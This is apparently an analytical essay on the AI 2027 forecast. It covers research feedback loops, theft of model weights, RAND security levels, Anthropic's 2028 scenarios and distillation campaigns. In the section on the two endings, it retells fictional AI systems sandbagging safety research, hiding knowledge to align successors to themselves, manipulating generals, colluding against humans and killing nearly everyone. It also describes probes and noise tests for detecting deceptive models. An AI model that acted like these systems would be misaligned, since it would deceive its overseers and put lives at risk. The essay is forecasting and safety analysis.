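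Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that Davidson and Epoch mostly measure how much less compute new methods need to reproduce old abilities, which misses abilities that old methods couldn't reach with any amount of compute. They also think better judgement can relieve the bottleneck, because a researcher who picks experiments twice as well needs to run half as many. People they surveyed at leading companies thought research would be 3.25 times as fast if everyone chose experiments as well as the best researcher rather than the median one.

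That is a good reply to the claim that experiments impose a fixed speed limit. It is weaker evidence for r = 4, because that figure depends on guesses about how quickly AI systems will gain such judgement. The AI Futures Project's revised forecast, *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), moved the expected date of full coding automation about three to five years later, largely because the group now expected smaller research speed-ups before that point.

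Cunningham and colleagues offer the most careful recent test. They ask whether AI systems could keep accelerating their own progress with no growth in human staff or compute, which is essentially what *Takeoff Forecast* assumes. The answer is yes if the following product exceeds 1:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last term at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the product to exceed 1, the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, meaning each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. They roughly estimate that this gain has been 9% since coding agents arrived, which makes the product about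 0.6.

On these figures, the feedback loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Workers' estimates of the productivity gain from AI were 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey and about 4 times at Anthropic, though people can easily overestimate such gains.

The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times from Ho (2026). Using ten would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, which the current 9% already exceeds. A faster rise in research effort would push the threshold back up, and the surge in OpenAI's internal coding suggests that effort is rising faster.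 The calculation shows what companies should measure, but it can't yet settle whether an explosion has begun.

Even a product above 1 might not last. AI may greatly improve the parts of training that are easy to check and leave others untouched. If training requires two processes and AI reduces the compute needed for only one, the other soon accounts for most of the total. A process running at half its maximum efficiency can also, at most, double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. A leader could pull far ahead during a spurt and then stall while its rival caught up.

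### How fast ideas leak

Algorithmic ideas spread more easily than chips, and companies often hire each other's researchers. The AI Futures Project thinks such leaks are why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. It therefore argues that Chinese talent wouldn't produce a lasting advantage in algorithms, but leaks would limit an American advantage just as much.

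If every useful idea leaked to DeepCent after two months, DeepCent could never be much more than two months behind in algorithms, however fast OpenBrain worked. This would explain why the lead stays the same in AI 2027 better than the multipliers do. But to stop the gap from growing at the August speeds, leaks would have to supply DeepCent with 15 of the 25 months of progress that OpenBrain makes each month.

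Rivals might not learn that much through the channels that work today. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's employees still go to parties and share houses with people from other companies in May 2027, and one remaining spy passes ideas to Beijing. By August the government is wiretapping employees, and it catches the spy. AI systems are also making most of the discoveries by then, so fewer humans understand the new ideas well enough to describe them. However, the release of Agent-3-mini in July gives rivals a strong model to study and perhaps distill.

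DeepCent would still need chips to use what it learned. In the scenario, Russia also steals algorithmic secrets but gains little from them because it has no major AGI project. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If that pattern continues, a leaked idea will be less useful to a project that has to train smaller models.

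Leaks are therefore likely to keep the race close while people do the research, as they have so far. This becomes less likely once OpenBrain makes a year of progress every week, because an idea that takes a month to reach China would then arrive four years out of date.

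## The theft of model weights in AI 2027

A stolen model helps a rival more than leaked ideas do, because the rival doesn't have to train it. In AI 2027, China copies the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, in February 2027. The Chinese company DeepCent can immediately use copies of Agent-2 as AI researchers, but it doesn't overtake OpenBrain, because it has only about half as many chips to run them on.

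### What a thief saves

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that weights are an attractive target because they contain the results of the data, research and enormous amount of computation that go into a leading model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's basic design, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and enough chips to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

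Stealing the weights would save more computation in the scenario. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain trains Agent-1 with 4 × 10²⁷ operations. In mid-2026 DeepCent and its partners have about half of China's 3 million H100e. If those chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, a run of that size would occupy all of them for about 11 weeks. DeepCent could probably manage that, but it would find it harder to reproduce the years of research that OpenBrain used to decide what to train.

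The scenario's models are also valuable because they do research. In early 2026 Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50%, and China could get nearly the same gain by stealing it. By January 2027 Agent-2 triples the speed of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2, so China can't study it by paying for access.

### Steal Agent-1 or wait

In mid-2026, Chinese intelligence thinks it could steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. If Beijing is willing to order a theft, it has to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, by which time the defences might be too strong.

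This rough calculation compares stealing Agent-1 with waiting for Agent-2, and assumes that a stolen model stays useful until the end of August 2027. Agent-1, stolen at the start of July 2026, would add half a month of progress every month for 14 months, or seven months in all. Agent-2, stolen at the start of February 2027, would add two months of progress every month for seven months, or 14 months. Waiting for Agent-2 is therefore better if the chance of stealing it is more than half the chance of stealing Agent-1.

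DeepCent's own progress makes waiting look even better. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to the scenario, predicts that DeepCent's AI systems will speed up its research by 50% by December 2026 even without a theft. Stealing Agent-1 would add little after that. But Beijing would have to decide whether to wait without knowing how good Agent-2 would be or when OpenBrain would improve its security.

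### From the theft to the August chip controls

In February 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to American officials, who are most interested in its hacking abilities. The president decides not to nationalize the company and adds security requirements to its defence contract instead. China steals the weights before the requirements can help. One of OpenBrain's monitoring systems detects the transfer early one morning, and the company tells the White House.

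The president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage, largely because the Tianwan zone has no outside network connections. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. The US government adds soldiers and intelligence officers to OpenBrain's security team, and by May another theft of the same kind would take more than three months.

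In August, the White House tightens its controls on chip exports. China keeps the chips it already has but finds it harder to get more, so AI 2027 predicts that the gap between the two projects will grow. Some Chinese officials want to try another theft, perhaps by getting people into a data centre. Others want action against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. Beijing also proposes arms control talks, without success.

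A second theft would be less useful than the first. DeepCent is only two months behind in August, so if copying a model took more than three months, DeepCent would build an equally good model itself before it had the stolen weights. However, Dean expects the best models to get smaller later in 2027, which would weaken the protection that slow copying provides.

### Why the theft doesn't close the gap

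Just after the theft, DeepCent has almost the same model as OpenBrain. But OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day and develops its successor, Agent-3, in March, while DeepCent still has to get Agent-2 running well on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips, which are harder to connect and program. In the scenario, Agent-2 does much of this work, and within about a month DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans. That seems optimistic, given how poor the software for Chinese chips is today.

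The shortage of chips remains even if the software works. The table uses Dean's figures for each project's AI R&D progress multiplier. The December 2027 figures assume that OpenBrain races ahead.

| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | DeepCent's speed relative to OpenBrain's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2x | 1.5x | 75% |
| April 2027 | 5x | 4x | 80% |
| August 2027 | 25x | 10x | 40% |
| December 2027 | 1,000x | 200x | 20% |

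DeepCent's research gets 2.7 times faster between December and April, but OpenBrain's gets 2.5 times faster, so their relative speeds hardly change. If DeepCent had stayed at 1.5x, it would have been working at 30% of OpenBrain's speed in April. The theft therefore keeps DeepCent competitive for a few months, after which DeepCent falls behind again.

Chips are the main reason DeepCent works at only about half OpenBrain's pace in August, but the difference in models probably matters too, since OpenBrain is using Agent-3 by then while DeepCent is still improving Agent-2.

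### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each level should be able to stop. Under Dean's more precise definition, a company reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping such an attacker from stealing its best model's weights in under two months. The last two columns show when he expects each project to reach each level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attackers' resources | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
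|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days | Before 2025 | By December 2025 |
| 2 | Professional hackers without a specific target | Up to $10,000 and several weeks | Before 2025 | During 2026 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million and about 10 experts | During 2026 | During 2026 |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million and about 100 people | By August 2027 | By April 2027 |
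| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion and about 1,000 people | By December 2027 | By December 2027 |

OpenBrain is between levels 3 and 4 when China steals Agent-2. By definition, it can't reliably stop an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency, let alone one that Beijing makes a top priority.

Higher security levels make research harder. Level 4 calls for four independent layers of security, and level 5 for eight, with the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is in use. In the scenario, about 5% of OpenBrain's staff work on security, but the company mostly stops them from doing anything that would slow research. The AI Futures Project also expects many researchers to quit if their employer moves them to a military base and takes away their phones.

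RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 wasn't yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of its experts thought the measures for level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

Algorithmic ideas are harder to protect than weights. A later RAND report, which extends the five levels to ideas, points out that companies can keep weights in one place, but ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Dean expects about 2,000 people at OpenBrain to know the most important recent ideas at the end of 2026, and 20 of them to be passing secrets to China. By August 2027 OpenBrain has restricted access to 200 people, including one spy. Dean bases his starting rate of 0.5% on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project.

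### Detection and sabotage

Dean drew partly on polls at two security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would probably steal a leading American model's weights before 2030. Seventeen thought no company would reach level 5 without government help and either legal requirements or strong legal incentives. Fifteen doubted that the government could get a whole AI project to that level within six months, even if it spent more than $100 billion.

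The scenario is more optimistic about the American response than the smaller group of ten whom Dean polled in January 2025. On average, they gave the US government a 47% chance of discovering a theft within a month and a 33% chance of responding urgently enough to reach level 5 within six months. Dean raised the odds of discovery because officials in his scenario are already watching AI closely. He also allowed a year for reaching level 5.

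If Washington didn't notice the theft of Agent-2, OpenBrain would have much less reason to improve its security, and China might be able to steal Agent-3 as well. DeepCent would still be short of chips, but OpenBrain would find it much harder to keep its models better than DeepCent's.

Sabotage has little effect until late 2027. Dean estimates that American attacks slow DeepCent's research by 3% in April, 10% in August and 40% in December, while Chinese attacks never slow OpenBrain's by more than 5%. Even without the December attacks, DeepCent's research multiplier would be about 333, a third of OpenBrain's.

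The late jump depends on American AI becoming far better at hacking than China's. The January group thought the United States could gain an extra month's lead within three months if its AI could handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as those China's AI could handle. In Dean's forecast, this ratio rises from 4 to 1 in August to 50 to 1 in December.

Sabotage is much less effective in AI 2027 than in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which predicts that a rival could stop a leading project. In AI 2027, isolating the data centres protects them fairly well for most of the year. If attackers had a larger advantage, both projects would be slower, and China would have less need to steal a model to stop OpenBrain from extending its lead.

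### What is known about real security in late 2026

In AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches security level 3 by mid-2026, which seems about right for the leading American companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 blog post, says their security is roughly at level 3, even though their models may now rival some of the most sophisticated hacking groups. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading companies were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Both are outside judgements, because companies don't publish their levels.

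No government is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading model. RAND counted one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and the French AI company Mistral in 2024. It didn't attribute either leak to a government. Known Chinese copying has relied on distillation, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

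The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a government that stole weights would want to keep the theft secret, and so might the company it stole them from. But the lack of a known theft does suggest that China has stayed within months of the frontier mostly by other means.

### Would free models make theft pointless?

Theft would matter little if China could download an equally good model. RAND agrees that there is no value in securing copies of a model that anyone can get. Dean thought the free models of 2025 were close enough to the best closed ones that American companies had little reason to spend much on security. Many of the free models are Chinese, so they are also a sign of what China can already do without theft.

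Agent-2 is different because OpenBrain keeps it secret. If the best free model is six months behind, the middle of the UK AI Security Institute's range, then in February 2027 it would be about as good as Agent-1 was in August 2026, and would make research 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Agent-2 makes research three times as fast, so stealing it would make DeepCent's research 50–100% faster than the free model would. That is a large gain, but much smaller than the gain over using no AI at all.

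The advantage would also be temporary. In AI 2027, other American companies have released models by July 2027 that are nearly as good as OpenBrain's automated coder was in January. The theft gives DeepCent access to Agent-2 about five months before it could have paid to use a similar model. In those five months, OpenBrain's research speeds up from three times the ordinary pace to more than ten times, so DeepCent would have been much further behind if it had waited.

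## The two-month lead and AI 2027's two endings

In October 2027, a committee in *AI 2027* has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, its newest model. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it do most of the company's research. OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect it is *misaligned*, meaning its goals differ from the ones the company tried to train into it. But stopping to find out would take time, and DeepCent, helped by a stolen model and leaked ideas, is only two months behind.

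### The evidence against Agent-4

The researchers have three reasons to suspect Agent-4. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some safety research tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. Finally, experiments on models the researchers misaligned on purpose suggest that OpenBrain's methods would neither fix misalignment nor reliably detect it.

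None of this proves that anything is wrong with Agent-4. The probes often give false alarms, and a model that does safety research has a good reason to think about takeover sometimes. The experiments on other models show only what could be wrong with Agent-4.

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and build a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. After someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Opponents of a pause tell the committee that it would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive suggests extra safety training and monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed.

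The scenario splits at a committee vote. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members switching sides would change the outcome.

### The race ending

OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes and the warning signs go away, but Agent-4 is still misaligned. It designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's.

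By November, DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States could use its AI to overthrow him, and his safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

The committee then gives Agent-5 more autonomy so that it can help win the race against China. In 2028, Agent-5 persuades American generals that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying weapons, and they agree to take humans out of military decisions. Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing. By the end of the year, AI-run factories are producing a million robots a month.

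DeepCent's newest model, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned. Its goals differ from Agent-5's, but the two systems agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029, they propose a peace treaty under which both countries replace their AI with a jointly designed system called Consensus-1. The governments think it will serve both peoples, but it serves the AI systems that designed it. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The United States had worried about losing the race, but this happens even though DeepCent never overtakes OpenBrain.

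### The slowdown ending and the merged data centres

In the other ending, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but cuts off the shared memory its copies use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside safety researchers. They question isolated copies about Agent-4's past research, and the copies contradict each other. The questioning reveals that Agent-4 has learned a great deal about how AI models work and hidden it so that it could align the next model to itself. This convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut it down.

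The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It is still misaligned, but it can't do much plotting without someone noticing. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold. In January 2028, a better training method produces Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. The slowdown has therefore set OpenBrain back about three months, which is longer than its two-month lead.

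By December, OpenBrain has lost its lead. It might have fallen behind without American cyberattacks, which by then are slowing DeepCent by about 25%. At that speed, DeepCent would need about two months and 20 days to make up a two-month gap.

In November, the president carries out a version of the contingency plan drawn up in August. Under the Defense Production Act, the five leading American competitors end their AGI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. As planned, this gives OpenBrain 50% of the world's compute, five times DeepCent's share. American companies own another 20%, but that compute is in small clusters, doing critical work or too hard to secure. The competitors' leaders don't fight the plan in court because they get a role in the merged project, and they trust OpenBrain's safety record less than OpenBrain does. S.K., a commenter on the critique *se gyges response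 to ai 2027*, thinks competition between American companies is friendlier because their workers exchange insights.

The extra chips speed up OpenBrain's research after the slowdown. By February 2028, OpenBrain's new model, Safer-3, has an AI R&D progress multiplier of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's model. That seems like a small advantage for five times the compute, given that OpenBrain was 2.5 times as fast in August with only twice the compute.

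The slowdown from transparency could explain it. Replacing Agent-4 with Safer-1 made research 3.5 times slower. By the methods used earlier, five times the compute should make research about 3.2 to 5 times faster. Together, these changes would make OpenBrain 0.9 to 1.4 times as fast as DeepCent, a range that includes the scenario's ratio of 1.33. This check is rough, since the later Safer models may lose less speed than Safer-1 did, but it suggests that the merger's extra compute mainly makes up for the speed lost to the safer design. With its old 20% share, OpenBrain's multiplier would have been about 80 to 105, well below DeepCent's.

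The merger gains OpenBrain little time. With OpenBrain at 200 and DeepCent at 150, OpenBrain's lead grows by about ten days a month. If DeepCent's figure doesn't already include the cyberattacks, which now slow China by 40%, the lead grows by about five weeks a month instead. When OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April with Safer-4, some people beg for more time to check that it is safe, but the company goes ahead because DeepCent is so close behind. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, though nobody could have been sure of that.

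DeepCent has heard about Agent-4 and suspects its own model has the same problem. But it is in no position to slow down, so Beijing chooses a safety method that seems quick and cheap, and the method doesn't work. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray China. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space because the American side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. They hide this deal inside a public peace treaty, which Consensus-1 again enforces. Safer-4 reports everything to the White House, while DeepCent-2 deceives Beijing. In 2030, China's AI systems help protesters overthrow the government, and countries begin to join a world government that the United States controls.

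### What a pause costs with a longer or shorter lead

The table shows where OpenBrain would be after the same three-month slowdown if it had started with a different lead. It assumes that DeepCent keeps its pace and steals nothing, and it leaves out the cyberattacks and the merger.

| Lead at the start | Position after three months | Closest match in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| None | Three months behind | December 2027 in the slowdown ending |
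| Two months | One month behind | The October 2027 vote |
| Six months | Three months ahead | Mid-2026, before the theft of Agent-2 |
| Two years | 21 months ahead | None |

If neither side has a lead, a side that pauses alone falls behind. In December 2027, the two projects are level and China wants a mutual slowdown, but the governments can't agree and both projects continue.

Finding out what is wrong with Agent-4 takes about a month, so a two-month lead is long enough for that but not for building a trustworthy replacement. The committee could have voted for the investigation alone, which would have used about half the lead, and decided about the rest later.

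A six-month lead, close to the real average of seven months, would cover the whole slowdown without a merger or sabotage. But it would run out if the safety work took nine months instead of three. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026 and OpenBrain doesn't slow down, though it has much less evidence of danger then.

With a two-year lead, OpenBrain could spend a year on safety and still be a year ahead of China. Its American competitors would be the more immediate problem, since they start the scenario three to nine months behind. OpenBrain couldn't safely pause for a year unless the government made those competitors pause too or merged the companies into one project.

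A longer lead also gives China more reason to attack. In August 2027, American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an enemy defenceless against cyberattacks. In the slowdown ending, China considers war because it fears the United States will build an insurmountable lead. A two-year lead would make pausing much safer but could make China more desperate, unless the United States used the time to negotiate.

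Even a long lead doesn't guarantee a pause. In both endings, the committee has the same two-month lead and faces the same evidence and public anger. In October, opponents of a pause argue that the United States can't risk stopping because its lead is too small. In November, when the lead is larger, OpenBrain's leaders argue that there is no reason to stop because they are winning. Anyone who accepts both arguments will keep racing whatever the lead is.

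Something similar happens in the slowdown ending. When OpenBrain moves ahead again in February 2028, Safer-3 suggests a deal with China as one option, partly because it would leave more time for safety. The president chooses to try to win outright instead.

### Why there are two endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend either ending. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. For the other ending, they went back to October 2027 and wrote what they thought was most likely to happen if humans stayed in control. They think the committee should vote to slow down, but disagree with many of the later decisions in that ending.

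In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Eli Lifland explained why AI 2027 has two endings. The team wanted to show which decisions separate success from failure, and worried that a single ending would make them look too confident. They also spent a while trying to write a slowdown that would still end well if safety work took more than two or three months, but couldn't come up with a realistic one because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were too hard to justify.

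AI 2027 keeps its successful slowdown short partly because it couldn't make a longer one believable, so the slowdown's length isn't evidence that three months would be enough. Lifland told Filan that even in the good ending, OpenBrain can't be very confident that things will go well.

### Objections to the fork

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic path in it, because the slowdown relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". For the slowdown to succeed, the copies of Agent-4 have to give themselves away under questioning, the rival companies have to accept the merger, a new training method has to work within months, and China has to hold off from war. Lifland largely accepts the criticism, and agreed with Filan that humanity gets luckier than it should in several places.

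AI 2027 also seems to dismiss a treaty too quickly. China wants a mutual slowdown in both endings. In the slowdown ending, both governments have already worked on ways to enforce an agreement, and engineers think these could work. But neither government wants to look weak or trusts the other to comply, so they reach no agreement. Seven months later they sign a treaty because their AI systems have convinced them that they can verify compliance.

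Kokotajlo and colleagues can reply that they were predicting what governments would do, not recommending it. In July 2026 they instead called for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The reply is convincing for the race ending, where the president thinks he is winning and has little interest in a deal. It is less convincing for the slowdown ending in December 2027, when the lead has gone and China is considering war. Governments might still fail to agree at that point, but a treaty seems much more plausible than the scenario suggests.

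Another problem is who controls the merged project. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the team's later work, describe AI 2027 as ending in either extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". After the merger, a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, including the president, controls the world's most powerful AI, and Congress has no control over the committee. A few people in the project fantasise about taking over, perhaps by training the AI to be secretly loyal to them. When OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4, it doesn't tell the public that the model has instructions to improve people's opinion of AI.

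The scenario includes some safeguards. Committee members can read each other's conversations with the AI, and both major parties get equal access to it during the 2028 election. Safer-1's readable reasoning also makes secret loyalties harder to hide. But these safeguards depend on the committee continuing to respect them. Before the merger, several other companies were within months of OpenBrain and could have acted as a check on it.

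The government could instead have ordered every American company to slow down and left them separate. That would have avoided much of the concentration of power and removed the pressure from domestic competitors. But OpenBrain would have kept its 20% share, and on the figures above its safer models would have been slower than DeepCent's. Unless it has a treaty, the United States may need to pool its chips if it wants to slow down and stay ahead.

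AI 2027 also gives little attention to the decision in Beijing. As *se gyges response to ai 2027* points out, it describes the Chinese company, DeepCent, and its operations in much less detail than the American company, OpenBrain. In the scenario, China's leaders have some of the same evidence about misalignment as the Americans, and they fear losing both the race and control of their own AI. Yet AI 2027 has no branch in which China slows down first, or in which DeepCent's safety work succeeds and OpenBrain's fails.

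## Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *2028* (2026), a policy paper with two scenarios that diverge over what Washington does about chips, whereas *AI 2027* branches on what a committee does with a suspect model. *2028* came out on 14 May, during President Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating export controls, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. It gives no monthly timeline or probabilities. Anthropic expects "transformative AI", which it likens to a country of geniuses in a data centre, to arrive by 2028.

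In a scenario with tight controls, Washington further restricts China's access to chips and chipmaking machines, pays for better enforcement, cuts off China's access to foreign data centres, punishes distillation and promotes American AI at home and abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing. China does not match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030, and its AI companies find few foreign customers outside a small group of autocracies.

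In the loose-controls scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or sells China more chips. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers get deeper into foreign infrastructure. American chips meet much of China's own demand, so Huawei and Alibaba can use older chips for cheap data centres in poorer countries. In its introduction to the paper, Anthropic warns of China "even overtaking America" in models, but in the scenario itself China gains power through adoption, and its models never overtake America's.

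### From 11 to 1 in chips to a year or two in models

One of Anthropic's two compute figures is that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These numbers match a CFR analysis that deliberately assumed Huawei would make twice as many chips as in CFR's median case, which gives under 3% and then 1%. Both sets of numbers cover only what Huawei makes, but ChinaTalk estimates that about two-thirds of the compute China can use comes from legal purchases, smuggling and renting.

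Anthropic's other figure, which it attributes to "one study", is that America will have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls. But *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) puts the current ratio at between 9 and 12 to 1, while the RAND and Epoch AI shares imply 6 or 7 to 1. Tighter controls would either preserve the present gap or widen it by more than half, depending on which estimate is right.

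Loosening the controls could change the ratio much more. Counting only chips made in 2026, the Institute for Progress estimated that the US would have 21 to 49 times as much compute as China with no exports or smuggling, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200. The world's stock of chips is growing so fast that a year or two of such sales would substantially change the overall ratio too. So far this hasn't happened, largely because Beijing has kept most H200s out.

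Anthropic doesn't explain how it gets from 11 to 1 to a lead of 12 to 24 months. The rough formula used earlier, in which better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, gives these lags:

| US–China compute ratio | China's stock triples every year | China's stock doubles every year | China's stock stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6.4 to 1** | 10 months | 13 months | 21 months |
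| **8.5 to 1** | 12 months | 15 months | 25 months |
| **11 to 1** | 13 months | 17 months | 28 months |

A lead of 12 to 24 months is a reasonable range for a ratio of 11:1. The growth of China's compute stock matters more than the starting ratio, which supports Anthropic's emphasis on acting early. But raising the ratio from 6.4:1 to 11:1 adds only three or four months if China's stock keeps growing at either of the two rates.

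The 8.5 row is close to a compromise that Phillips-Robins and Tan propose. Washington would sell China chips no better than those China can make in quantity, and cap the number to keep the ratio at about 8 or 9 to 1. By this formula, America's lead would be one to three months shorter than at 11 to 1.

The real lag has averaged about seven months, shorter than any lag in the table. Anthropic attributes the difference to Chinese talent, evasion of the chip controls and distillation.

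### How distillation works and who has done it

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's work or invent practice tasks for it. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about customers who break the seller's terms, use fake accounts or trick a model into revealing reasoning that its maker keeps hidden.

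In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

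In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign yet. By September it had named seven Chinese laboratories, and one Alibaba operation had involved 151 million exchanges with Claude, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report in The Hacker News. American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies that month. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't easily check.

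None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out. Alibaba hadn't answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold China back.

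Tian is right that distillation is common. Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly", according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. But Tian's defence of the technique doesn't address the fake accounts.

### How far distillation replaces chips

Distillation is a way round a chip shortage, because a company that buys Claude's answers to train its own model is using chips in someone else's data centre. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and adds that getting access to a banned service is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

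Lambert estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve the later stages of a model's training. His team used about 20 billion tokens for a comparable stage of its Olmo 3 model. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. By the same conversion, the Alibaba operation would have yielded 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Volume is only a rough guide to the benefit, however, because training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes produces a worse model than training on a weaker one's.

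Distillation is also becoming a poorer substitute. The best models now depend heavily on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from which attempts succeed. Most of the computation goes into generating those attempts, and the model has to generate them itself. A company can use Claude's answers to get started but needs its own chips for the rest. Lambert concluded in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation was losing importance for this reason, though it still helps when a company enters a new field. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a model builder at the company Zyphra, reaches the same conclusion and suggests that Chinese companies could pay human experts for similar data if they had to.

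Stopping distillation would therefore make Chinese models more expensive and might delay some of them, but nobody has shown that it would add many months to the lag. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the published accusations don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI overall. Lambert also cites the investor Kevin Xu, who worries that cutting off companies that rely on copying could force them to learn to take the lead, which they might otherwise never do.

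### What Anthropic wants the lead for

Anthropic gives military, political and safety reasons for wanting a long lead. Its military example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026 that can find and combine software flaws on its own. Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had it. Its political reason is that whoever leads will set the rules for AI.

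On safety, Anthropic argues that a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments afraid to regulate. A long lead would relieve that pressure and give Washington more influence over Beijing in talks about safety. It adds that Chinese companies are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common *jailbreak* (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American models.

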